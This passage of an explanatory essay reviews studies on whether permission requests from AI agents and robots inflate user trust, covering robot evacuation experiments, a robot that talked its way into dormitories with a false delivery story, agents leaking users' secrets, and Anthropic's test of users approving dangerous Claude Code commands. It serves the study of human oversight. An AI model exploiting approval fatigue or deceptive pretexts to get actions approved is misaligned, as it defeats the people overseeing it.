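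Users need to be able to judge a request as well as read it. A user can read every word of a draft and still miss a wrong price if she doesn't know the right one. In Wu and colleagues' study, the assistant sometimes asked for data the task didn't need. When it did, the share of participants who chose "share always" fell from about 83% to 74%, as Help Net Security reports, so some people noticed. But about 90% shared unneeded data in at least some scenarios, often because it seemed harmless or they assumed the assistant needed it.

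*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists preventing "meaningless approvals" as an open problem for agents whose users mainly approve actions. Better requests might help with part of this problem. In Pochampally and colleagues' study, 15 of the 20 students wanted better previews of what the agent was about to do. A preview gives an attentive user something to judge, though users can still approve the action without reading it.

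## The view that role and situation matter more than manners

According to the third view, how politely a system asks makes little difference. People go along with it mainly because of its role (what it seems to be there to do, and on whose behalf) and the situation, such as whether they are in danger or in a hurry. Users would then approve most drafts from an email agent their employer provided, even if it asked bluntly, but would rarely let an unknown program send emails, however nicely it asked.

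Most of the evidence comes from experiments with robots. Researchers can station one in a corridor or outside a door, have it ask for something questionable and watch what people do. These experiments mainly measure compliance, which doesn't require trust.

### Following a robot through smoke

In the best-known experiment, described in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested whether people would follow an emergency robot after seeing it make mistakes. Twenty-six volunteers agreed to follow a robot to a conference room and read an article there. The researchers did not mention an emergency. The robot carried an unlit sign reading "Emergency Guide Robot", and a hidden researcher controlled it. It took 13 of the volunteers straight to the room, but led the other 13 into the wrong room first and circled twice.

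While each volunteer was reading with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. The volunteer opened the door to find smoke and the robot, now brightly lit, pointing its arms towards an exit at the back of the building, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). Exit signs marked the doorway the volunteer had come in through. Wagner, one of the researchers, notes in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that people tend to leave a building in an emergency by the door they entered. All 26 volunteers followed the robot instead.

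The researchers had expected the robot's mistakes to make people less willing to follow it. Only 13 people saw those mistakes, so the result is compatible with about 75% to 100% of people following such a robot. The study could have missed a modest effect of the mistakes, but a large one is unlikely.

The researchers then tried worse failures on a few more people. In one version, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told the volunteer that it had broken down. People still followed it, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute. In another, the robot directed six volunteers to a dark room with furniture blocking the entrance. Gizmodo reports that two squeezed past a couch and went in, two stood by the robot until the researchers came to get them, and two left through the emergency exit. All six said afterwards that they wouldn't trust the robot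 again. In a passage quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers write that errors during the emergency itself were the only thing they found that stopped people from following the robot.

Following the robot was clearly a mistake only in the dark-room part of the experiment. In the main version, the robot pointed to a real exit, and volunteers who didn't know where the fire was could reasonably assume that the robot had that information, so they were not necessarily overrelying on it. It is more worrying that the robot's poor record seemed to make no difference to them.

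*Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) recounts that several volunteers said the lit sign had made the robot seem more legitimate. The researchers who ran the experiment suggest that the robot may have become an "authority figure" under time pressure. Both explanations fit the view that role matters, but the experiment varied only how badly the robot performed. Everyone saw the same sign, and the researchers did not compare a polite robot with a blunt one, so the experiment shows very high compliance but not whether role or courtesy caused it.

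### People did abandon a bad robot in a virtual maze

The same group got a different result in online experiments. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), participants had to find their way out of a maze that looked like an office building. Before each of two rounds, they chose whether to have a robot guide them. The robot went straight to the exit, wandered before finding it, or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight.

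In one version, participants had 60 seconds to "survive" an emergency. Of the 30 people whose robot did well in the first round, 29 chose it again, compared with 31 of the 60 whose robot did badly. In the other version, participants earned a bonus of up to a dollar for getting out quickly, and more of them chose a bad robot again (42 of 60). For a good robot, the figure was 25 of 30, and the difference between the two groups could easily be chance. Of the 42 who stayed with a bad robot, 20 did not say that they trusted it, and 12 of those 20 said they were curious. These 12 complied without trust, for a reason unrelated to the robot's role or manners.

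It isn't clear why a robot's bad record mattered so much more in the virtual emergency than in the smoke. Part of the reason may be that people forgive mistakes made in a different task. The maze robot had failed at getting people out, whereas the robot in the smoke had only taken a bad route to a conference room. But this can't fully explain the difference, because Wagner also describes a virtual office evacuation in which people lost trust in a robot that had made its mistakes on the way to a meeting room. A well-timed apology restored some people's trust.

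*The Development of Overtrust* suggests instead that actual danger makes people more willing to shift responsibility to a robot. This is plausible, but the maze experiments give it little support. About 85% of participants chose the robot in the first round when money was at stake, but only 70% did in the emergency version, where many said they didn't want to put their lives in the hands of a machine. Only the emergency robot had a sign identifying its role. The sign may still have helped, since the two versions differed in other ways, but it didn't guarantee that people would follow the robot.

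The explanation most relevant to permission requests is that people in the maze were asked whether they wanted the robot. The volunteers in the smoke had to think of the alternative themselves, and many apparently didn't. Wagner reports that few of them noticed the exit sign because they were focused on the robot. Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, in *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*, say a third noticed the other doorway. If an explicit question made people stop and consider the robot's record, that would support the view that asking permission protects people. But nobody has compared the two procedures in the same building, so this is only a guess.

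### Offers, orders and crowds

Wagner's group later ran a larger evacuation with physical robots, reported in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023). They set off a smoke alarm during an experiment with 112 unsuspecting people, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% followed it. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, a preregistered study, repeated a physical evacuation in virtual reality and found that people's choice of exit and trust in the robot closely matched the original. A virtual setting can therefore produce realistic behaviour, at least when it is immersive and follows the same procedure.

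An offer to lead someone to an exit is a kind of permission request, but Nayyar and colleagues compared one robot with several and did not test an offer against an order. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) imagines a robot either asking people if they need help finding an exit or "authoritatively" demanding that they follow. He suspects that a commanding presence may sometimes be necessary to persuade people to leave. If he is right, a polite question could reduce compliance in a fire, when people most need to follow a good robot.

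People don't always follow a robot with an emergency role, either. Wagner describes a physical evacuation experiment by another group in which the robot persuaded only about 12% of evacuees to follow it. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports that people in his own group's simulations often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions.

A crowd is part of the situation, so its influence supports this view, but an explanation could partly counteract that influence. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, had a robot direct people one way in a simulated emergency while animated characters went another. People were more likely to follow the robot if it explained itself, which shows that what a robot says can matter even in an emergency. The result doesn't show that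 explanations make people trust a robot too much, since someone who learns why the crowd is going the wrong way has a good reason to follow the robot.

### A robot at a locked door

Booth and colleagues placed a robot outside student dormitories at Harvard and had it ask passers-by, "Would you let me in?" If someone ignored it and kept walking towards the door, it added "Please!" Signs at the entrances warned residents not to let strangers follow them in, and less than a week before the study students had received an email about thieves who got in that way. The robot was not authorised to enter, and it carried a camera.

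In another version, the robot posed as a courier for Robot Grub, a fictional food delivery company. It carried a box of cookies and added, "I am making a delivery." For comparison, the researchers placed the plain robot inside the building and had it ask to be let out.

| Version | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain robot asking to leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
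| Plain robot asking to enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Food courier asking to enter | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

The courier got in with 76% of individuals and the plain robot with 19%. The odds that an individual would help were 16 to 5 for the courier and 3 to 13 for the plain robot, so the odds ratio is

(16/5) ÷ (3/13) ≈ 14

This is a very large effect, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 69. Booth and colleagues report a lower figure, 6.73, because their analysis combines individuals and groups, and groups usually let the robot in regardless of how it looked.

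Both robots asked the same polite question, so politeness alone isn't enough to get a robot through a locked door. Thirteen of the 16 people who met the plain robot did not help it. Many people described the encounter as "weird" and said they couldn't work out what the robot wanted. Almost everyone who met the courier robot believed it was delivering cookies.

The comparison doesn't show whether role matters more than manners, because the courier differed from the plain robot in two ways. It looked like a courier, and it gave a false reason for its request. Giving a reason is itself a courtesy. A plain robot that said "I am making a delivery" might have done nearly as well as the courier, as might a silent robot with a box of cookies. The researchers would have needed to test both to find out which change mattered.

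The courier's success doesn't seem to reflect greater trust in machines. In interviews afterwards, people who had met the courier rated their trust in autonomous systems at 3.06 out of 5 on average, and those who had met the plain robot at the entrance rated theirs at 3.10. People who trusted such systems more were somewhat more likely to help (a correlation of 0.38), but trust in the two groups was too similar for this to explain the difference between the robots. However, the question was about autonomous systems in general, and people may well have trusted this particular robot more when it was carrying cookies.

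In 15 encounters, across all the versions, someone said that the robot might be a bomb. The robot still got help in 13 of them, including from seven of the eight individuals who mentioned a bomb. Only 16 of the 39 individuals who didn't mention one helped. This doesn't mean that fear made people open the door, because the difference was not statistically significant and the interviewers asked the two groups different questions. They asked helpers what "concerns or hesitations" they had, but asked people who refused why they had done so. This gave helpers more of an invitation to mention a bomb, and some may only have thought of it during the interview.

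Booth and colleagues count every successful entry as overtrust, which is too broad under the definition used here. Some people had other reasons to open the door. One woman said she let the courier in solely to share the video on Snapchat. People also hold doors open for other people. The researchers cite a US aviation report in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. Individuals let the plain robot in much less often, so if anything they were warier of it than the airport employees were of human strangers.

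### Other doors and odder requests

Researchers from Ghent University and the security company Kaspersky got a similar result at an office building in the centre of Ghent. According to IT-Online, their robot stood near a secure entrance and asked staff if it could follow them through the door, and 40% let it in. When it held a pizza box from a well-known chain, staff "readily accepted" its role and seemed less inclined to question it, though the report gives no figure for this version. In another test, the robot made friendly conversation and got personal details, such as dates of birth, from all but one participant. That result fits the view that courtesies lower people's guard at least as well as it fits the view that role and situation matter more, but the researchers apparently didn't test an unfriendly robot.

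Washburn and colleagues changed how clear a robot's purpose was without making it any more polite. Students followed a delivery robot around a university library and had to decide where to put its packages. Outside one common room that looked private, only two of 11 individuals took an unlabelled package inside, while five of seven took a labelled one in. The samples are tiny, and the robot also spoke to three of the seven, but the pattern matches the one at the dormitory, where people were more willing to act once they knew what the robot was for.

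*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) provides the clearest evidence that people comply without trusting. Participants met a companion robot in a home that either worked properly or made mistakes. The robot then made unusual requests. Participants rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but its faults made little difference to whether they did what it asked. The kind of request mattered more, including whether its effects could be undone. Washburn and colleagues add that 27 of the 40 participants poured orange juice on a plant when the robot told them to, and that none of them mentioned the robot's authority as a reason.

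This last detail doesn't fit well with the "authority figure" explanation of the smoke experiment, because most people obeyed a home companion, which has no obvious authority. Robots can also get people to persist when they would rather stop. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, participants practised a visual search task, and a coach urged them to continue when they asked to stop. They complied with a robot coach for up to 11 minutes, though less than with a human coach. How human the robot looked, and whether it was in the room or on a video link, had only weak effects.

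### Did people obey the robot or the experimenter?

Volunteers in an experiment may do what a robot says because they think the experimenter wants them to. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the researchers who ran the smoke experiment considered this explanation. They also suggested that volunteers may have known they weren't in real danger, or may have followed the robot to be polite. In Wagner's slides, volunteers rated the emergency low on realism, which makes it more credible that they knew they weren't in danger. Washburn and colleagues suggest that someone who has already agreed to take part may also find it easier to agree to whatever comes next.

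Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, designed a virtual-reality experiment to deal with much of this. A robot gives participants a tour of a university building, lets them explore on their own and tells them that they are free to go anywhere and that any visible exit will work. In a second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors, and then a gunman attacks. The robot tells some participants that it is powering down, which shows what people do without its advice. It advises others to hide, then tries to lead them towards the gunman and away from nearby exits. People who follow it can't be doing so because they think the simulation gives them no choice, although some may still want to please the researchers.

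The dormitory experiment avoids the problem more simply, since passers-by didn't know they were in a study. But they may still have let the robot in out of politeness. Booth and colleagues point out that people who treat robots as social actors may find it rude to shut one out, even if they know it is a security risk. If courtesies inflate trust, the same awkwardness should lead users to approve an agent's polite requests. It can't have been very strong here, since few individuals helped the plain robot. Groups helped it much more often, perhaps because people felt safer in company or assumed that somebody else would object if something was wrong.

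### Feeling that there is no choice

Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, criticise the smoke experiment for asking volunteers whether their decision to use the robot showed that they trusted it, which invites people to say yes. In three pilot studies, they avoided mentioning trust and asked people why they would or wouldn't comply.

In one of these studies, 50 people read about a robot they had never seen before. It asked them to follow it out of a building during a fire alarm, to put their driving licence or other ID on its back, or to unplug another robot's internet cable. All three requests included the word "please". 94% said they would follow the robot out, while 26% said they would give it their ID and 32% said they would unplug the cable. When people learned that a specialist such as a security guard had sent the robot, the last two figures rose to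 38% and 44%.

These answers are hypothetical and not very stable. When the researchers showed other participants videos of robots making the same requests, between 66% and 88% said they would unplug the cable, depending on the robot. Even so, the gap between the fire and the ID was large in both studies. Who sent the robot made less difference than what it asked for, so situation may matter more than role.

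People's explanations are at least as informative as the percentages. In the fire, some said they would follow because they didn't know where else to go. Weerawardhana and colleagues argue that people in this position don't feel they have a choice, so their compliance doesn't necessarily show trust. The same could be true of the volunteers in the smoke.

Someone deciding whether to approve an agent's email is in a different position. She is not in danger, can usually take a minute to read the draft, and has an obvious way to refuse. Her situation is closer to that of the people whom a robot asked for ID, and manners did seem to matter to participants there. They preferred a friendly tone for the ID and the cable, and one explained that people are less likely to listen to someone who sounds angry. In the fire, many found an automated voice persuasive because it conveyed how serious the situation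 was. Courtesies may matter least in emergencies, which would make evacuation experiments a poor guide to their importance elsewhere.

None of these experiments varied a robot's role and its politeness separately, so they can't show that one matters more than the other. At the dormitory, researchers could have both the plain robot and the courier ask "Would you let me in?" half the time and say "Open the door" the other half. With an email agent, they could tell some users that it came from their employer's IT department and others that it came from an unknown developer, have each version make both polite and blunt requests, and plant the same wrong prices in the drafts. If role matters more than manners, users should approve many more of the wrong prices from the IT department's agent than from the unknown developer's, and the wording of the request should make little difference for either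 agent.

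## Does being asked for permission raise trust?

Several experiments have compared systems that ask before acting with systems that simply act, and asking usually made little difference to people's trust in the system. The main exception was an agent that asked only when it seemed about to reveal something sensitive. These results count against the simplest version of the inflation view, in which an agent gains its user's trust just by asking. But they don't rule out overtrust, because few of the experiments varied how well the system did its job, and none did so in a way that could show whether people trusted it too much.

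### A travel chatbot that asks for confirmation

The largest direct comparison comes from Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing automation and control*. Employed adults in Germany played an office worker requesting a business trip. One chatbot filed the request as soon as it had enough information. The other used the same language model, but listed the details and waited for the user to confirm them. The analysis covers 462 participants, of whom 233 used the chatbot that acted and 229 used the one that asked, although the abstract gives the total as 451.

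Afterwards, participants rated their trust, their autonomy, and how transparent, easy to use and useful the chatbot was. Asking had no significant effect on any of the five ratings (for both trust and autonomy, p = 1.000 after correction for multiple tests). When the researchers analysed all five ratings together, the difference between the two groups was barely significant (p = 0.047), and the chatbot's approach explained only about 2% of the variation. The paper doesn't report each group's average ratings, so it is unclear what the difference was.

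Asking could still have had a modest effect on trust despite the corrected p-value of 1, because the researchers tested many effects and raised the p-values to compensate. A large effect is unlikely, since without that correction, a comparison of groups this large has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation.

It is less clear whether the result would apply to an agent with access to someone's email. The trip was imaginary, so a wrong date would have had no consequences for participants. The trust questions were about whether the chatbot was trustworthy and would avoid harming or taking advantage of the user, and none were directly about its competence. Most of the autonomy questions were about how freely participants could decide how to do the task, which a confirmation step at the end barely changes. Someone could feel equally free with both chatbots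 and still strongly prefer the one that asks before spending their money.

### An agent that asks only about sensitive messages

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Matters*, gave participants more to lose by using their real personal information. They recruited 450 Americans and had an AI agent chat with simulated people on each participant's behalf, either in a work meeting or in a family discussion about travel plans. Each participant had supplied three facts relevant to the discussion and three that they wouldn't want the others in the chat to know, such as a difficulty at work.

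The researchers gave each agent all six facts, only the three harmless ones, or no personal information. Every participant whose agent had all six facts saw it include at least one secret in its messages. The researchers also varied whether the agent asked for approval before every message, only when a separate program flagged a message as possibly sensitive, or never. Fifty people used each of the nine combinations.

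The table shows average trust on a seven-point scale, estimated from the paper's regression. The figures are for a man of average age and AI literacy without a bachelor's degree, but the differences between them apply to everyone.

| What the agent knew | Always asked | Asked about flagged messages | Never asked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six facts, including secrets | 4.57 | 5.06 | 4.48 |
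| Only the harmless facts | 5.45 | 5.22 | 5.43 |
| No personal facts | 5.53 | 5.43 | 5.22 |

Among people whose agent knew their secrets, asking selectively raised trust by 0.49 points compared with always asking. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.93, so the true effect could be very small. People trusted the agent that never asked about as much as the one that always asked. When agents had no secrets to reveal, asking selectively did not raise trust, and the estimates were slightly lower than for always asking.

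Selective asking therefore reduced the loss of trust that came from giving the agent too much personal information. When the agent always asked, people trusted it 0.88 points less if it had their secrets than if it had only the harmless facts. When it asked selectively, the gap was only 0.16 points.

Perceived control may explain part of this. Among people whose agent knew their secrets, those asked selectively rated their control 0.48 points higher on a five-point scale than those asked every time, even though approving every message gives people more actual control. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests tire users and push responsibility onto them, while occasional requests come when users want a say. Tiredness seems unlikely, since each agent wrote only five messages. The selective agent may also have looked more careful. Participants in every group saw warnings about sensitive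 messages, but only the selective agent changed its behaviour in response to them.

Selective asking raised trust by half a point, but about the same number of people stopped a leak. Of the 50 people who approved every message from an agent that knew their secrets, 31 noticed that it had included something sensitive, and 30 of them removed at least one secret. With the selective agent, 34 of 50 noticed and 28 removed something. Any secret that the selective agent failed to flag also went straight to the other people in the chat.

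Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that permission requests cause overtrust, but it doesn't establish that they do. The figures only roughly indicate how much each agent revealed, because removing one secret doesn't mean removing all of them. People may also have undertrusted the agent that always asked. Zhang and colleagues also replaced 14 participants for whom the flagging program had failed badly, for example by never flagging a real leak, so the remaining participants saw selective asking work better than it sometimes would in practice.

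### Robots that ask and robots that take over

In *The Role of Trust in Proactive Conversational Assistants* (Kraus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021), 42 people, mostly students, planned two home-improvement projects with a small humanoid robot. They chose tools and methods for building a nesting box and a candle holder, and earned points for good choices. The researchers tested four levels of initiative:

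- *None*: the robot waited for the person to ask for help.
- *Notification*: the robot offered help, which the person could take up or ignore.
- *Suggestion*: the robot recommended an option, gave a reason and asked, "Should we choose this solution?"
- *Intervention*: the robot chose an option itself and explained why.

Only the third robot asked for permission unprompted. The first two recommended an option and asked the same question, but only if the person requested or accepted help. Overall trust didn't differ significantly between the four. Participants rated the robot that offered help as more competent and reliable than the one that took over, but their ratings of the robot that asked permission unprompted didn't differ significantly from those of the one that took over. Each robot had only 10 or 11 users, so the study could reliably detect only very large differences, of more than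 a standard deviation.

The robot always recommended or chose the best option, whichever approach it used, so people who thought the robot that took over was less competent were underestimating it. If people in other experiments trust a system that asks permission more than they trust one that acts without asking, they too may be undertrusting the system that acts rather than overtrusting the one that asks.

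The same group tested a household robot in *Including Social Expectations for Trustworthy Proactive Human-Robot Dialogue* (Kraus, Wagner and colleagues, 2022). In the study, 163 people watched interactive videos and chose how to respond to the robot. The researchers added a fifth robot that adapted to the situation. For instance, it asked before putting away groceries but threw away an empty bottle without asking. On average, people trusted this robot most and the one that always took over least, but no two robots differed significantly in trust after correction for multiple comparisons.

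People's choices are more informative than their ratings. In one scene, the user leaves a half-read newspaper on the table to answer the phone. When the robot asked whether to tidy up, 23% accepted, and when it simply started, 20% let it continue. In the scene with the empty bottle, 77% accepted when asked and 88% let it continue. People were responding mainly to whether they wanted the robot's help. If polite questions were very hard to refuse, many more people should have agreed to let the robot tidy away the newspaper. However, refusing a robot in a video with a click is probably easier than refusing one at home.

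*Exploring the Impact of Confirmation and Interaction During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) is more favourable to asking for permission. More than 100 people took part in a video study of a home robot with three styles of interaction. The researchers concluded that communication and explanation improve trust, but that a robot may often need to confirm its actions before acting. They also found a divide between people who valued speed and people who put control first. A divide like this could explain some of the null results, since a permission request that pleases one group and annoys the other might leave the average unchanged.

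### Control and trust can come apart

One explanation of how permission requests inflate trust is that being asked makes people feel in control, which makes them trust the system. Two papers from 2026 cast doubt on parts of this explanation, although neither tested permission requests.

*When Interfaces “Act for You”* (2026) analysed 72 people who completed online shopping tasks with a chat assistant. In some tasks, the assistant recommended products and the person did the clicking. In others, it added products to the cart, applied coupons and chose the shipping, and the person could undo its choices. All participants received brief statements from the assistant, and half also received a short preview of what it would do and a reason.

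When the assistant gave brief statements, people trusted it 0.35 points less when it acted than when it only recommended, and they felt 0.61 points less in control. With previews and reasons, they trusted it about 0.62 points more when it acted, though their perceived control hardly changed. An agent that announces its plans may therefore avoid much of the mistrust that comes from acting alone, even if it doesn't wait for approval. Previews didn't reliably change how often people reversed the assistant's choices, so there is no clear sign that the extra trust made them careless. Eye tracking showed that people who saw previews also looked at the result of the assistant's action about a third of a second sooner.

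However, the size of the effects is hard to interpret. The paper describes its scales as five-point but reports an average transparency rating of 5.176, which is impossible on such a scale. The mistake may be only in the description of the scales.

In the other paper, *The Influence of Robot Autonomy on Sense of Control and Trust Towards a Robot* (Woźniak, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2026), participants in four online experiments told a robot avatar which box to collect, and each box was worth a certain number of points. Some of the robots could disobey. People generally trusted a robot more if it disobeyed to get them a better result than if it disobeyed and got the same result. The exception was a robot that tried to prevent losses but did so unreliably. The researchers measured trust with a game played afterwards, and found that trust was unrelated to how much control people felt they had.

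In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people who felt more in control trusted the agent more. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues measured both control and trust with questionnaires at the end of the session, and someone who liked the agent may have rated it highly on everything. Measuring trust with a game makes this less of a problem. If control and trust are only loosely connected, permission requests could still make people bolder, as the tick boxes did in the privacy experiments, without making them think better of the agent.

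### Asking for corrections can lower trust

Some systems ask people to correct the system's work. A permission request differs in that it comes before an action, but the two often overlap. For example, a user who changes the price in a draft before approving it has both corrected the work and given permission.

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, build on an experiment they published in 2020. In that experiment, people who gave feedback to an image-recognition system trusted it less than people who gave none, and they underestimated its accuracy. The inflation view would predict the opposite. The finding is more informative than a difference in trust ratings alone because the researchers knew how accurate the system was.

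The 2026 paper expands that experiment. The system drew boxes around objects in pictures. Some participants adjusted the boxes, while others only said whether the system had classified the object correctly. Those who adjusted the boxes rated the system as less accurate and trusted it less. All the groups thought the system was getting worse over time, although its accuracy stayed the same.

The researchers led some participants to believe that the system was learning from their feedback, but this made no significant difference. That is surprising given the studies of fair procedures that Honeycutt and colleagues cite, in which people trusted human decision-makers more for considering their input and less for ignoring it. Perhaps correcting the system made participants notice its mistakes, since adjusting a wrong box takes time and attention that a correct box doesn't need.

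Two further experiments used a task with no clear right answer. The system classified texts by topic, and participants adjusted its list of the words most relevant to that topic. Giving more detailed feedback didn't lower trust or perceived accuracy. Participants in every group thought the system was improving, although it wasn't, so the feedback can't explain their optimism.

Honeycutt and colleagues argue that adjusting a box in a picture feels to people like fixing an error, while choosing words in a text feels like teaching the system to think like them. Subjectivity may not be the whole explanation, because pictures and texts also differ in other ways. If subjectivity does explain the difference, a user may trust an agent less if it has her correct the prices in its emails, but not if it lets her adjust the tone.

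But people who trust a system less don't always use it less. Honeycutt and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people were more willing to use an imperfect system if they could correct its errors. A user might trust her email agent less after correcting it several times but still give it more work, because she knows she can fix its mistakes.

### Which experiments could have shown overtrust

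A fair test would vary both the system's competence and whether it asks permission. Most experiments that compared asking with acting without asking kept the system's quality constant. Hennekeuser and colleagues used the same model for both chatbots, and the robot that helped with home-improvement projects always gave the best advice. The shopping experiment varied what the assistant did and explained, but not the quality of its choices.

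Zhang and colleagues come closest, because some of their agents revealed secrets and others didn't, though they didn't vary the agents' accuracy. In their experiment, selective asking made people's trust depend less on whether the agent knew their secrets. That could be a sign of overtrust, since an agent that leaks secrets deserves less trust than one that doesn't. But it could also be reasonable, because a leak-prone agent is less dangerous if it stops to ask first. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to count the secrets that reached the other people in the chat and compare the counts with the trust ratings.

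Woźniak and colleagues varied how useful the robot's decisions were, and people generally trusted it more when its decisions were more useful. But their robots obeyed or disobeyed and never asked for permission. Honeycutt and colleagues knew their system's true accuracy, but they studied requests for corrections. They report that, in the image task, giving feedback lowered trust whether or not the system improved in response. Together, these experiments have most of what a good test needs, but none combines a permission request, a known error rate and a measure of whether people let the errors through.

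### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what people had to lose. With the imaginary trip to Munich, they had nothing to lose. Pochampally and colleagues found that students using an AI agent trusted it least when it emailed a professor (3.10 out of 5). Trust didn't fall in the same way for checking which assignment to submit, although that task was arguably more important. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people are most wary of actions that they can't undo and that other people can see. The study didn't include an agent that asked first, so we can't tell from it whether asking would have restored trust. But the results suggest testing for an effect with tasks such as sending an email, rather than planning a schedule.

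Trust also depends on timing. The household robot that always took over was unwelcome when it reached for a half-read newspaper but welcome when it cleared away an empty bottle, and people's trust in it rose from the first scene to the second. An agent that always asks and one that never asks will both sometimes get the timing wrong, so an experiment that averages over good and bad moments may find no difference between them. This fits the view that role and situation affect trust more than manners do.

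A question can also reveal how confident the system is. When a robot explains why a cordless screwdriver is the best tool and asks whether to use it, the person learns that the robot has an answer and a reason for it. If an agent says, "I'm not sure this is the current price list. Should I send the email anyway?" the user learns that the draft may be wrong. The first question could raise trust and the second could lower it, although both are polite requests for permission. None of these experiments compared these two kinds of request.

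When an agent asks permission for only some actions, people may also take its silence on the rest as a sign that it is sure about them. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 10% of an agent's actions are harmful, and that it asks about 80% of those and 5% of the others. Only about 2% of the actions it takes without asking are harmful, so its user has good reason to worry less about them. If it asks about only 30% of the harmful actions, that figure rises to almost 8%. The user can't easily tell these two agents apart, because both ask questions that look equally careful, and the mistakes that distinguish them are in the actions they don't ask about. If selective permission requests do cause overtrust, it will probably do the most damage in those actions.

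## Do people check what they approve?

A permission request can stop a bad action only if the person answering notices that the action is bad. Software asked people to agree to things for decades before AI agents did, and research on those older requests suggests that many people answer without reading them.

### What licence screens taught people

In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Some versions asked politely, and some had button text stressing that the choice was voluntary. Both features made users less likely to consent. Politeness should have raised consent if polite requests are awkward to refuse, and reminding users that they were free to refuse should have raised it if the bus-fare technique works on screens.

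Böhme and Köpsell argue that people had clicked through so many end-user licence agreements, the legal text users must accept before installing software, that they accepted anything that looked like one. A polite request looked less like a licence screen, so fewer people accepted it automatically. They used response times and visits to the online help to distinguish automatic answers from considered ones. They concluded that politeness slightly increases consent, but that the habit of accepting has a stronger effect.

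The experiment had so many users that it could have detected a difference of about one percentage point, so the effects may be small. There was also no right answer, so lower consent doesn't show better judgment. Polite dialogs may have stood out in 2010 because they were unusual. If every agent now asks politely, people may have come to click through polite questions routinely.

Later studies of cookie notices also suggest that wording matters less than habit and layout. More than 60% of popular European websites displayed these notices after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, according to *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), and users quickly tired of them. Berens, Dietmann and colleagues (2022) found that a notice's explanatory text did not significantly affect whether people accepted cookies. Making "reject" a link instead of a button had by far the largest effect.

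People may also skip the text because they don't think it's worth reading. *Blind Consent?* lists people's reasons for not reading online agreements: they take too long, they are all the same, the companies are reputable, and there is no choice but to agree. When the researchers challenged such beliefs on a simulated music website, more people read the agreement. Changing how long the agreement seemed also led people to understand it better and reject it more often. At least some careless consent is therefore a decision that reading isn't worth the effort, and designers can influence that decision.

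### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. In manual mode, it asks for approval first. Users approve 97% of these permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

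A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because an attentive user would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that the same people can be critical when the question is different. But the two rates measure different things, since someone may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

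An experiment is more informative because the researchers know which command is bad. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers refused it (13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

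Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automated check, which blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers refused six of the 116 it missed, so adding their review would have helped very little. But they might have been more careful if they had seen only a few prompts.

The study has several limits:

- Testers worked in an environment supplied for the study, so a destructive command threatened nothing of theirs. Some may have assumed that the vendor had made everything safe. On the other hand, they knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual.
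- Nobody varied the wording of the prompts, so the study can't show whether a politer or blunter question would have changed the result.
- There was no group without prompts. Asking may have helped testers catch the 13.6%, or it may have made them less watchful than they would have been otherwise.
- Anthropic published the results while announcing that the automated check would become the default, so it had an interest in human review looking poor.

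Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, which makes it hard to tell poor judgment from a strong readiness to approve. Suppose they refused 3% of them, the same as the overall rejection rate among Claude Code's users. Then d′, the measure of how well people tell right from wrong, would be

d′ = z(0.97) − z(0.864) = 1.88 − 1.10 = 0.78

This is slightly better than the 0.59 for users in the earlier made-up example. The bias measure c would be −1.49, compared with −0.55 in that example, meaning the testers were much more inclined to approve. On this assumption, they could tell dangerous commands from safe ones to some extent, but approved nearly everything.

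Data from ordinary use gives the experiment some support. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, and people who approve by hand may do different work from people who use the automated check.

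### People can do better than this

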